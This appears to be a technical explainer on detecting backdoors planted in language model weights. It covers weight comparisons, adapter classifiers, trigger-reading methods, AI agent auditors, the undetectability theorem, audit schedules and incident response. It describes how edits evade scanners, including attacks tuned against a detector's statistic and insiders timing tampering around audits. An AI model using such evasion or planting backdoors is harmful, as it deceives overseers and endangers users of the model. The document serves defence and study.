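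Someone with the model files can also read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. In the UK exercise, a simple classifier trained on activations correctly flagged one of the underperforming models across many tests. It also raised false alarms over the harmless quirks, and the auditors struggled to judge when to trust it. In AuditBench, tools that used activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest type of model, but barely changed it or slightly lowered it on the others.

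Activations seem most useful for checking an existing suspicion. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that activation classifiers can accurately separate triggered from normal behaviour, but need example prompts that set off the backdoor. Their own scanner examines attention only after the leak has supplied candidate triggers. Hughes and colleagues instead measured how strongly a token disrupts the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. Filtering their suspected triggers by this measure removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers.

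An auditor who doesn't yet suspect anything specific could search the training data for odd phrases that keep appearing with odd answers. It is unclear how much this helps in practice, because Anthropic gave three teams both the data and the weights, so the exercise doesn't show how much the data alone contributed. Hughes and colleagues also point out that the attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples. If the attacker edited the weights directly, the data would contain no poisoned examples to find.

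The company with the coding assistant can search its own fine-tuning data, but it has no access to the base model's training data and can only try to extract parts of it from the model. It should try this before fine-tuning, because afterwards the model may leak the company's own examples instead. The finished assistant then needs a separate scan, just as it needs a separate approval.

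## Auditing a trained model by reading its weights

Unlike a behavioural audit, a weight audit doesn't depend on finding the input that triggers a backdoor, since the weights that produce the backdoor are always in the file. But it's hard to tell which of billions of weights are wrong when nobody knows what the right values would be. The simplest solution is to compare the model with a version the auditor trusts.

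### Comparing a model with a trusted version

Suppose the company with the coding assistant suspects that somebody edited a neuron during fine-tuning. Its engineers kept a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, so they can subtract the old weights from the new ones. In the table, each neuron has three incoming weights, and the last column gives the length of the change.

| Neuron | Weights before | Weights after | Change | Length of change |
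|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.52, −0.23, 0.16 | 0.02, −0.03, 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.40, −0.60 | 0.29, 0.44, −0.52 | −0.01, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | −0.06, 0.13, 0.74 | 0.04, −0.07, 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.40, −0.50, 0.20 | 0.34, −0.48, 0.29 | −0.06, 0.02, 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.10, 0.20, −0.10 | 0.70, −0.10, 0.50 | 0.60, −0.30, 0.60 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning changed every neuron, but neuron 5 changed about ten times as much as the others. The outlier calculation from *Neural Cleanse* turns this into a score. The median length of the changes is 0.09 and the median distance from it is 0.02, so one unit of the score is 0.02 × 1.4826, or about 0.03. Neuron 5 is 27 units above the median.

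Without the earlier copy, the engineers would have seen nothing odd. The new weights of neuron 5 have a length of 0.87, while those of the other neurons have lengths of 0.59 to 0.75. The same calculation puts neuron 5 only one unit above the median.

This test works if the attacker changed a few neurons a lot, but a rank-one edit can change every neuron by the same amount. Suppose a two-by-two matrix has one row per neuron. Adding 0.1 to all four entries is a rank-one edit, while adding 0.1 to only the top left and bottom right entries is a rank-two edit. In each case, both rows change by the same amount, so neither stands out.

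The two changes differ in how many rank-one pieces they contain. Singular value decomposition splits any change into such pieces and gives the size of each, called its singular value. The first change has singular values of 0.1 and 0.1, so its largest piece makes up 50% of the total, while the second has 0.2 and 0, so its largest piece makes up all of it. A high share means the change mostly follows one pattern, which a simple rule linking a trigger to a response might produce.

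Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs to compare every upload with its stated base model. They expect fine-tuning and quantization to change the weights broadly, and a backdoor to change a few vectors by a lot. The comparison reveals only changes made after the base model, so it misses any backdoor the base model already contained.

### Harmless fine-tuning can look suspicious

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) applied both tests to real models and flagged any row whose change was more than 3 standard deviations above the average. One test used Phi-2 after an edit to about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion weights. The edited model ranked the same next token first as the original did on all eight ordinary prompts, but the comparison gave one row a score of 226.

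That score depends little on how large the edit was. If only one of *n* rows changes, its score is about √*n*, even when the change is tiny. Phi-2's vocabulary matrix has 51,200 rows, and √51,200 is about 226. The score is high because almost nothing else changed, and in that case comparing the files' hashes would also have revealed the tampering.

Finding an edit among the changes of ordinary fine-tuning is harder. Tanveer compared three modified copies of a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

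| Copy | Matrices changed | Highest row score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 20.4 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 196 | 14.1 | Yes |

The harmless copy scored almost as high as the poisoned one, although it was trained on only half as many examples. The number of changed matrices distinguishes the directly edited copy from the other two, but only because that copy hadn't also been fine-tuned. In two further models, Tanveer's attempts to plant a backdoor produced scores above 90, even though the backdoor did not work when tested. A high score is therefore a reason to look at a row more closely, but it doesn't show that anybody poisoned the model.

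Tanveer also built a scanner that compares a model's weights with a reference, when one is available, and tests the model's behaviour. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious" too, so it cleared none of them for use. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so even the four correct verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem.

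### Learning what normal adapters look like

An auditor can set better thresholds by first measuring many fine-tuned models known to be clean. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) did this for LoRA adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. LoRA adapters are convenient to audit because the file contains only the change to the base model, so the auditor doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights.

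Their detector examines four matrices in one layer of the attention mechanism. For each matrix it computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy of the shares, which is 1 bit for the even split in the two-by-two example and 0 for the single piece;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme entries dominate.

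This gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter as clean or poisoned by multiplying each number by a learned coefficient and converting the total into a probability.

The researchers tested the method on three models, each with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each model, they trained 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build the detector, and another 50 of each to test it. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly. Because each detector was tested on only 50 clean adapters, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%.

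The test attacks closely resembled those used to build the detector. Both sets used the same two triggers, a rare token and a short phrase, and poisoned 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The clean test adapters also came from four of the eight datasets that supplied clean examples for building the detector. Every adapter in the main test changed only one layer, whereas public adapters usually change many. The choice of layer strongly affected how well clean and poisoned adapters separated, which the study scored at 0.79 for layer 21 but only 0.07 for layer 9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

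Results on small models may not carry over to large ones either. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study of the same general approach in which performance fell as models grew. A random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one 100% of the time for models with 1.5 billion weights, but 65% of the time for models with 7 billion. Guessing would give 50%. The company's base model is larger than either, with 27 billion weights.

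### Reading words from the weights

Khilar's method identifies a likely part of the trigger, which gives the auditor something to look for that a label of "poisoned" does not. If fine-tuning trained a model to respond to a particular word, the early layers that process the input should have changed in a way that affects this word more than others. The method therefore measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on the vector for each token in the vocabulary. It doesn't run the suspect model, but it needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model.

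The clean versions are essential because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. When Khilar ranked all tokens in two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 8.0 in the suspect model and averages 7.8 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while another scores 3.0 and averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first is only half a standard deviation above normal, but the second is ten above and goes to the top of the list.

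In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 backdoors, across two models with about 360 million weights each. With only 14 successes, the true success rate could still be as low as about 81%. Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the test triggers, so it wasn't tuned to them. But all the backdoors came from the same artificial task, in which the trigger makes the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question.

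The method finds weight changes that reveal the trigger, but these aren't the changes that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so an auditor can't repair a model by undoing the changes that revealed the trigger.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for words that describe the hidden behaviour. They took the largest rank-one pieces of the difference in weights between a suspect model and its base, and estimated which output tokens each piece makes more likely. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list. They tested this on a model with 4 billion weights in 12 settings, some designed to leave little trace in the model's ordinary answers. The best variant of the method put a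 word describing the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 settings.

This score overstates how easily an auditor would find the backdoor, because the researchers chose in advance which words to look for. A real auditor would have to notice "whale" in lists full of unrelated tokens without knowing to look for it.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A related trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. Fine-tuning had trained them to detect the phrase, as it might train the company's assistant to detect the name of an internal product. An auditor who finds such a phrase therefore has to run the model with and without it.

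### Finding edited neurons without a reference

The company has no earlier version of the base model it downloaded, so it can't subtract anything from it. It can still look for neurons that are unusual within the model. Zeng and colleagues explain why their own attack, Lazarus, tends to leave such neurons. Each edited neuron has to push one token's score above all the others, and the size of its push has an upper limit:

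size of push ≤ ‖*g*‖ · ‖*u*‖ · ‖*d*‖ · ‖*h*‖²

Here *h* is the input, *g* and *u* are the two vectors that determine the neuron's activity, and *d* is the direction it adds to the output. The limit holds because silu(*z*) is never further from zero than *z*, and the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. If the input has a length of 2 and the neuron must add a vector of length 20 to the output, the lengths of *g*, *u* and *d* must multiply to at least 5. If that product is below 1 for all the other neurons, the edited one stands out. In a real model, some ordinary neurons also have large products.

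The researchers therefore combined five measurements of the last gated layer into a detector, again using logistic regression. They used 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the detector on 151 of these and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 unedited.

| Measurement | Edited checkpoints flagged, of 35 | Clean checkpoints flagged, of 31 |
|---|---|---|
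| Unusual product of the three lengths | 29 | 14 |
| Extreme rank on all three lengths | 30 | 10 |
| *g* and *u* point the same way | 27 | 4 |
| *d* points towards one token | 27 | 3 |
| *d* is unusually long | 25 | 5 |
| All five together | 32 | 3 |

Together, the five measurements detected 91.4% of the edited checkpoints with a false positive rate of 9.7%. None of them would be much use alone. The product of the lengths, for example, flagged nearly half of the clean models.

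These percentages come from small samples. For an observed share *p* in *n* cases, Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval of

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 32 of 35 the interval runs from about 78% to 97%, and for 3 of 31 it runs from about 3% to 25%. Even these intervals are too optimistic, because the formula assumes independent cases. All 114 edited checkpoints are variants of three base models, 38 of each, and the researchers divided them at random, so the detector was fitted on edited versions of every base model in the test. Fitting it on checkpoints from two base models and testing it on edited versions of the third would have been a harder and more informative test.

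The attack also shaped the choice of measurements. The researchers derived three from how Lazarus constructs its neurons and the other two from an AI system's analysis of edited checkpoints. The 91.4% measures how well the detector recognises more edits of a kind its designers had studied. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector still needs tests on other kinds.

### AI agents as auditors

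An AI agent can investigate whatever looks odd in a particular model instead of taking only fixed measurements. Zeng and colleagues gave all 217 checkpoints to two agents, one running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent examined one checkpoint at a time for up to two hours. It could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference version, no description of the attack and no hint about where to look. It then had to call the checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined. Four audits failed to finish, and the table counts them as no decision.

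| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra detected 73% of the edits (confidence interval about 64% to 80%), and Opus detected 56% (about 47% to 65%). Both almost never flagged a clean model, and the upper ends of the confidence intervals for their false positive rates are about 5% and 7%. The agents missed more edits than the statistical detector but raised far fewer false alarms, and they were not trained on labelled examples of the attack.

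The agents differed most in how they treated models where they found nothing. Astra never called a checkpoint clean, while Opus sometimes did, including 47 that had been edited. Astra's caution is better suited to security, since failing to find an edit in two hours doesn't show that none exists. But an auditor that abstains on 99% of clean models can't approve anything, so the company would have to decide in advance what to do with an undetermined model.

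A prompt can easily spoil such a test. In an earlier trial, an agent running Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in one model, but its instructions included an example that happened to name one of them. A second agent with the same instructions examined the unedited original, misread a normal feature of the attention mechanism and reported tampering. Zeng and colleagues disclose this and don't count the trial as a blind test.

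In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents plant backdoors in models that process both images and text, then asked an agent to find them. This auditor could read a model's weights but not run it, and had no clean version for comparison. They reported that it flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. In the edited models, it found isolated neurons of unusual size, signals routed through normally inactive parts, and weights that pointed towards particular output words such as "Safe".

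The paper doesn't name the auditing model or give the number of clean models it examined. For its other experiments, the paper lists seven backdoored models made from five originals. If the auditor examined those seven and flagged them all, its true detection rate could be as low as 65%. If the clean models were the five originals, its true false positive rate could be as high as 45%. So the perfect score is statistically compatible with Astra's 73%.

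The backdoors may also have been easier to find than Lazarus. The attacking agents often had to carry a signal from the image-processing part into the language model so that a nearly invisible pattern in an image could control the answer, and this left traces in several places. The Lazarus edits in these tests changed only six or seven neurons in one layer.

### Attackers who know the scanner

All these detectors did well against attackers who weren't trying to evade them. But Hong and colleagues warn about attackers who design their edits around a known defence. That warning applies to weight audits too, since such an attacker can test edits against a published scanner.

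Khilar found a way to defeat the trigger-reading method. Attackers who only restricted which weights they changed lowered its success rate slightly, to 12 of 14 backdoors in one test and 10 of 12 in another. When the attack targeted the statistic it relies on, the method found the trigger in none of eight models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. In all eight models the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but not in the combined ranking. A revised method might find it there, but an attacker could then adapt to the revision.

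The other researchers make similar concessions. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to their detector, and call adaptive attackers an open problem. Zeng and colleagues write that no single audit can guarantee safe behaviour. Dabholkar and colleagues report no test against an attacker who tries to hide from their auditor.

Using several different audits should make evasion harder. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that backdoors designed to escape comparisons of the models' outputs or internal signals could still be detected in the weights, and that those designed to escape weight comparisons could still be detected by the other methods. An attacker would have to evade both kinds of audit at once, probably without knowing exactly which versions the defender runs. Combining audits still doesn't guarantee detection, and cryptographers have proved that for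 some models no combination of efficient tests would be enough.

### The undetectability theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that someone who builds a model can hide a backdoor from every efficient auditor, even one who can read all the weights. For any test that a computer can run in a reasonable time,

| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) | ≤ *ε*

where P is a probability and *ε* is so small that nobody could notice it in practice. If a test flags 10% of clean models, it also flags almost exactly 10% of the backdoored ones, so its verdict carries no information.

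As Khilar summarises it, the theorem covers two types of two-layer network. In both, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training sets only the second layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with others that look equally random but contain a secret pattern, and anyone who knows the pattern can use it to change the model's answers.

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. For one type of network, the problem is to distinguish random points from points with a faint wave-like regularity in a secret direction (continuous learning with errors). For the other, it is to find a weak pattern that involves only a few of many variables (sparse principal component analysis). Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but cryptography commonly relies on assumptions of this kind. If somebody found an efficient algorithm, the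 guarantee would no longer hold.

Khilar cites two later proofs that extend the result, one for pretrained image models and one for a class of deeper networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would find nothing. None of these results shows that the backdoors people can plant in today's language models are undetectable. The proofs apply to cleverly built networks and don't make cruder edits harder to find. Astra found most of the Lazarus edits without any reference.

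The theorem rules out a universal scanner. A model can pass every existing audit and still contain a backdoor, and better audits can't remove that possibility when an untrusted supplier built the model from scratch.

Auditors may be better off when the attacker can only poison training data. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that training can't install a trigger check that is too complicated to learn, and that an auditor can in principle reconstruct any check that training did learn. The argument doesn't apply to attackers who write the weights directly, as in Lazarus, because they don't need training to install the check.

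The theorem also concerns an auditor who has only the finished model. An auditor with a trusted copy from before the tampering can subtract one set of weights from the other and see that they changed, however random the new ones look. If the random numbers in the first layer came from a published seed that the attacker couldn't choose, the auditor could regenerate them and compare them with the model's. Proof-of-training-data, which derives the seed partly from the training examples, allows this kind of check on a model's initial weights.

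## How often to audit and what to do with the result

An audit applies only to the weights it examined. Someone could edit the coding assistant's weights the next day, and the company would keep using the altered model until it noticed the change. Auditing more often can shorten that period, but it takes more computing time and produces more false alarms.

### The expected exposure window

Suppose the company audits its model every *T* days, and an attacker is equally likely to tamper with it at any moment between two audits. On average, the next audit comes *T*/2 days after the tampering. If each audit has a probability *d* of detecting it, independently of earlier audits, the company needs 1/*d* audits on average. The first comes after *T*/2 days and each of the others adds *T* days, so the expected exposure window is

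*T*/2 + (1/*d* − 1) · *T* = *T* (1/*d* − 1/2)

The statistical detector by Zeng and colleagues flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints. With *d* = 0.914 and an audit every 30 days, the window is 30 × (1.094 − 0.5), or about 18 days. A perfect detector would only reduce it to 15 days, while halving the audit interval with the same detector would reduce it to about 9.

### Repeating the same scan

The formula assumes that every audit is a new chance to find the tampering, but this detector calculates five measurements from the weights, so it gives the same result every time if the weights haven't changed. Running it again would not have found the three edited checkpoints it missed.

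With a scan like this, the company finds the tampering at the first audit or not at all. If it replaces the model *L* days after the tampering, the expected window is

*d* · *T*/2 + (1 − *d*) · *L*

The table compares the two formulas for a model that stays in use for a year after the tampering.

| Audit interval | Expected window if every audit is independent | Expected window if the scan always gives the same result |
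|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17.8 days | 45.1 days |
| 7 days | 4.2 days | 34.6 days |
| 1 day | 0.6 days | 31.8 days |

Scanning daily instead of monthly takes 30 times as much work but shortens the time that tampering goes undetected by less than a third, because most of that time comes from edits the scan can't detect.

AI agents probably fall somewhere between these two cases, since an agent may investigate the same model differently the second time. GPT-6 Astra found 73% of the edited checkpoints. If it had a 73% chance of finding any given edit in each audit, two audits would find 1 − 0.27², or 93%. If it always found the same 73%, a second audit would add nothing. Zeng and colleagues ran only one audit per agent and checkpoint, so their results don't show which case is closer.

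Repeating an audit is worthwhile mainly when the model, the detector or the auditor's knowledge has changed. A company that approved its base model in October 2026 had good reason to scan the unchanged model again in November, when Zeng and colleagues described the traces that Lazarus leaves. A user's report of strange behaviour is also a reason to retest the model, because the report may contain part of the trigger.

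Comparing hashes takes little compute and shows whether the model has changed. With *d* = 1 and an hourly check, the expected window for changes to the approved file is half an hour. The company can then run the weight scan only when a file has a new hash or a better detector becomes available.

### Fixed, random and event-driven schedules

A fixed schedule is easy to plan, and outsiders can easily check that the company followed it. But anyone who knows the dates can tamper with the model just after an audit, which lengthens the wait until the next one from an average of *T*/2 to the full interval *T*. An insider who needs the altered weights for only a few days could restore the original before the next audit.

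Random timing prevents an attacker from planning around the audit schedule. For example, a program could run each morning and select the model for an audit that day with a probability of 1 in 30. This costs as much on average as a monthly audit, but the date of the last audit doesn't help an attacker predict the next one. The company could also combine the two methods by auditing every 60 days and adding random audits with a daily probability of 1 in 60.

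| Schedule | Average wait if the attacker doesn't know the dates | Average wait if the attacker acts just after a scheduled or random audit | Chance of an audit during a five-day attack that starts then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0% |
| Daily chance of 1 in 30 | About 30 days | 30 days | 16% |
| Every 60 days, plus a daily chance of 1 in 60 | About 22 days | About 38 days after a scheduled audit | 8% |

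If the attacker doesn't know the audit dates, random timing makes the average wait between tampering and the next audit twice as long as a fixed schedule does. This is because random audits leave some long gaps, and tampering is more likely to fall into a long gap than a short one. The advantage of random timing is that an audit could happen during any attack, even a short one.

Game theorists study this kind of choice as an inspection game, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to check. Suppose an insider gains *g* by tampering undetected and loses *p* if caught. If an audit takes place during the attack with probability *q* and detects it with probability *d*, the insider's expected gain is

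(1 − *qd*) · *g* − *qd* · *p*

This is negative when *qd* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *p*). If the insider would lose nine times as much by getting caught as they hope to gain, *qd* has to exceed 10%. With *d* = 0.914, *q* has to exceed 10.9%. For a five-day attack, a 2.3% chance of an audit each day is enough, which averages about one audit every 44 days.

If the company were certain that nobody would tamper with the model, it would stop paying for audits, and tampering would become attractive again. Suppose an audit costs *c*, detects tampering with probability *d*, and prevents a loss of *H* when it does. The company is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when the probability of tampering is *c*/(*dH*). This is also how likely the insider is to tamper in the game's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its choice. Cheaper audits therefore reduce tampering,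 while harsher punishment only reduces how often the company has to audit.

These numbers are hard to estimate, and the calculation works best when the attacker is an insider. An anonymous attacker in another country may lose nothing when the company finds the edit, so no realistic number of audits would deter them. Auditing at random times also can't make up for a detector that misses the edit. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam told ITPro that catching experimental edits doesn't prove a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it.

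With an event-driven schedule, the company audits the model after events such as a new version, a conversion, a move to another supplier's servers or a break-in. A change that goes through the release process then gets an audit before anyone uses it. Someone could bypass that process by editing the file directly in storage, so the company also needs frequent hash checks to detect the change and start an audit. For most companies, event-driven audits, hash checks and a few random audits to deter insiders make better use of the budget than scanning the same weights every month.

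### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose a model hub scans 100,000 models, of which 100 (1 in 1,000) have been tampered with. A detector with a 91.4% detection rate and a 9.7% false positive rate would flag about 91 of those 100 models and about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 91 of the 9,781 flagged models, or 0.9%, would have been tampered with.

For a share *r* of tampered models and a false positive rate *f*, the general formula is

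P(tampered, given a flag) = *rd* ÷ (*rd* + (1 − *r*) *f*)

The detector is still useful. Before the scan, each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of having been tampered with. A flag raises this to about 1 in 107, and a pass lowers it to about 1 in 10,500. But a hub that banned every flagged model would ban more than 100 models from innocent publishers for each tampered one.

The false positive rate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 3% to 25%. If 1 in 1,000 public models is tampered, the share of flagged models that are tampered would be 3% at the low end of that interval and 0.4% at the high end. The 1 in 1,000 figure is an assumption, because nobody knows how many public models are tampered, and the real proportion could be far lower.

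A company with a single product has a similar problem if it releases a new version every month. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.903¹², or 71%. In practice, though, the versions are probably similar enough that the detector flags either most of them or none.

### A cheap check followed by a different one

To reduce false alarms, the hub can give the flagged models to a different auditor. Running the same detector again wouldn't help, because it would flag the same models. GPT-6 Astra classified 72.8% of the edited checkpoints and 1.0% of the clean ones as tampered. If its errors are independent of the detector's, the numbers change as follows.

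| Stage | Tampered models remaining | Clean models remaining | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 91 | 9,690 | 0.9% |
| Also called tampered by Astra | 67 | 94 | 41% |

Each agent audit takes up to two hours, so checking only the flagged models takes at most about 19,600 hours, compared with 200,000 for all of them. Using Astra alone to check every model would also be less precise, since only about 7% of the models it classified as tampered would really be tampered.

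Requiring both auditors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. The detector missed 9 tampered models and Astra failed to confirm another 25, so about a third of the tampered models passed the audit.

The 41% is also optimistic because both auditors examine the same weights, so a clean model with naturally unusual neurons might mislead both. In the worst case, the detector would already have flagged every clean model that Astra wrongly flagged. About 970 clean models would then be flagged by both, and only 6% of the models flagged by both would be tampered. The best second check therefore uses different evidence. For example, Microsoft's scanner for leaked triggers runs the model instead of measuring its weights, and a comparison with the declared base uses a file that the first check did not use.

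The benefit of a flag also depends on the circumstances of the audit, as this table shows. The table again assumes independent errors.

| Share of models tampered before the audit | Share tampered among those flagged by the detector | Share tampered among those flagged by both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.7% |

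An audit flag deserves a much stronger reaction if the company has just found an intruder in its model storage, because tampering is then much more likely than on an ordinary day. This is another advantage of event-driven audits.

The hub also has to decide what to do with models that the second auditor neither accuses nor clears. Since Astra abstained on nearly every clean checkpoint, almost all the false alarms would end up in this group. The hub could publish these models with a notice of the audit findings, and a company could use one for tasks where the model has no access to passwords or live systems.

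### What guidance and law ask for

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security. The recommendation sets no calendar interval. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft said reliable detection requires comparison with the base model. Zeng and colleagues say hubs should display a model's provenance and audit status before anyone downloads it, and customers should ask suppliers for evidence of audits. OWASP AI Exchange advises developers to record the checksums of approved weights after training and compare them before deployment and on each update.

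Kirkwood objected that Microsoft recommended using AI agents as auditors without giving operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. The paper does report detection and false positive rates, but for a set of checkpoints of which more than half were edited. A company that audits mostly clean models has to account for its lower rate of edited models before it can estimate how many investigators it needs.

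In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards for cloud services, asks model providers to have an independent audit at least once a year, plus further audits based on risk and after significant changes, such as retraining or a new use. It also asks them to scan model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each step of the lifecycle and at every handover. Providers should compare the hashes of checkpoints at least once a year, depending on the risk, or after any change of hands, and verify signatures whenever somebody loads a model from storage.

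A yearly hash comparison gives little protection. It detects every change to the file, but on average only half a year after the change. A signature check at loading helps much more if servers restart often, but not if a server runs for a year without a restart. Under the guidelines, auditors must assess whether the scanning frequency fits the provider's risk, but there is no minimum detection rate for the scans, so a provider could follow the schedule exactly with a scanner that finds almost nothing.

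In the European Union, *Article 15* of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning and model poisoning. The article doesn't specify how often to audit a model or which method to use.

Article 15 also defines model poisoning more narrowly than security researchers do, as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". Editing the finished model seems to fall under a more general duty to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities. It is less clear how that duty applies to an employee authorised to change the weights.

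The duties in Article 15 start later than lawmakers first planned. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The European Union now applies them from these dates:

| High-risk systems | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
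| Systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

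The amended Act also makes it easier to obtain evidence for an audit. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing on the information and technical access it will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. For the systems it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office can order access, require a company to keep data and documents, and appoint outside auditors.

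The company's coding assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it. Its engineers have to choose an audit schedule themselves, and the guidance from Microsoft and OWASP is a better starting point than the yearly minimum.

### Quarantine and confirmation

Suppose the detector flags the assistant in June. The company has to decide whether to stop using it before anyone knows if the flag is right. Stopping is worthwhile if

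probability of tampering × expected daily damage > daily cost of the outage

If the probability of tampering is 0.9%, quarantine is justified only if the expected damage from a tampered model is more than 107 times the cost of the outage. At 41%, 2.4 times is enough. The decision is easier if quarantine causes little disruption. The company could switch to another approved model, or keep the assistant running without permission to execute commands or use the network, so that programmers can still ask it questions.

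Engineers should copy the suspect files, the logs and, if possible, the contents of memory before a restart destroys evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends storing logs, where feasible, in a form that nobody can alter, so they remain useful in an investigation.

To investigate the flag, the engineers first compare the file's hash with the approved manifest, which shows whether the file changed before or after approval. They then compare the weights with copies saved before fine-tuning, quantization and other steps. If seven neurons changed far more than the rest, the engineers can check which words those neurons promote and which inputs activate them.

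The strongest confirmation of a backdoor is a change in the model's behaviour. If the engineers find a likely trigger, they can run the model with and without it in an isolated environment, and repeat the test with the suspicious neurons set to zero. If the unwanted behaviour appears only with the trigger and stops when the neurons are set to zero, it is hard to explain as an accident. If the engineers find no trigger, they may have to leave the case undecided and choose a different model.

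### Returning to a clean checkpoint

Once the engineers have confirmed the tampering, the safest response is usually to go back to a version from before it happened. OWASP AI Exchange recommends deployment tools that support such a rollback. The most recent backup may contain the same edit, so the engineers shouldn't restore it automatically. If an improved detector finds an edit made a year earlier, every backup from that year may be affected.

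The company should therefore keep approved versions for as long as the model or anything derived from it is in use. Twelve copies of the 54-gigabyte model take up 648 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The engineers also need to add the older version back to the list of approved models and remove the tampered one. Otherwise, the check at loading may reject the clean model and accept the tampered one.

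The rollback fixes only the model. The attacker may have used the assistant's access to steal passwords or install other programs, so the company has to replace every credential the assistant could read and examine the machines it ran on. Zeng and colleagues recommend logging an agent's commands, file changes and network connections, and these logs can show whether the backdoor activated. Programmers should also review the code the assistant wrote during the exposure window. If the company doesn't find out how the attacker got in, the attacker can tamper with the restored model too.

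### Tracing derived models

Other teams may have built on the tampered checkpoint. If they made three fine-tuned versions and quantized each in two ways, the company has nine more models to check. Each has a different hash, so the company has to find them through its provenance records.

Teams should quarantine each model derived from the tampered one until somebody has examined it, since fine-tuning or merging may not have removed the backdoor. An adapter trained on the tampered model doesn't contain the edited weights, but it was trained to work with them, so the team should test it again on the clean base model. A team that used the tampered model's answers to train another model should also check those answers for the unwanted behaviour.

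If the company has given any of these models to customers, it has to tell them. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that model providers pass on information about vulnerabilities and how to fix them. A useful warning lists the hashes of the bad files and the dates they were available, so customers can search their own records.

### Pruning

Sometimes there is no clean version to restore, for example because the supplier's base model was already poisoned. The owner can then replace the model or try to repair it. Fine-Pruning, a well-known repair method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean data and then fine-tunes the model.

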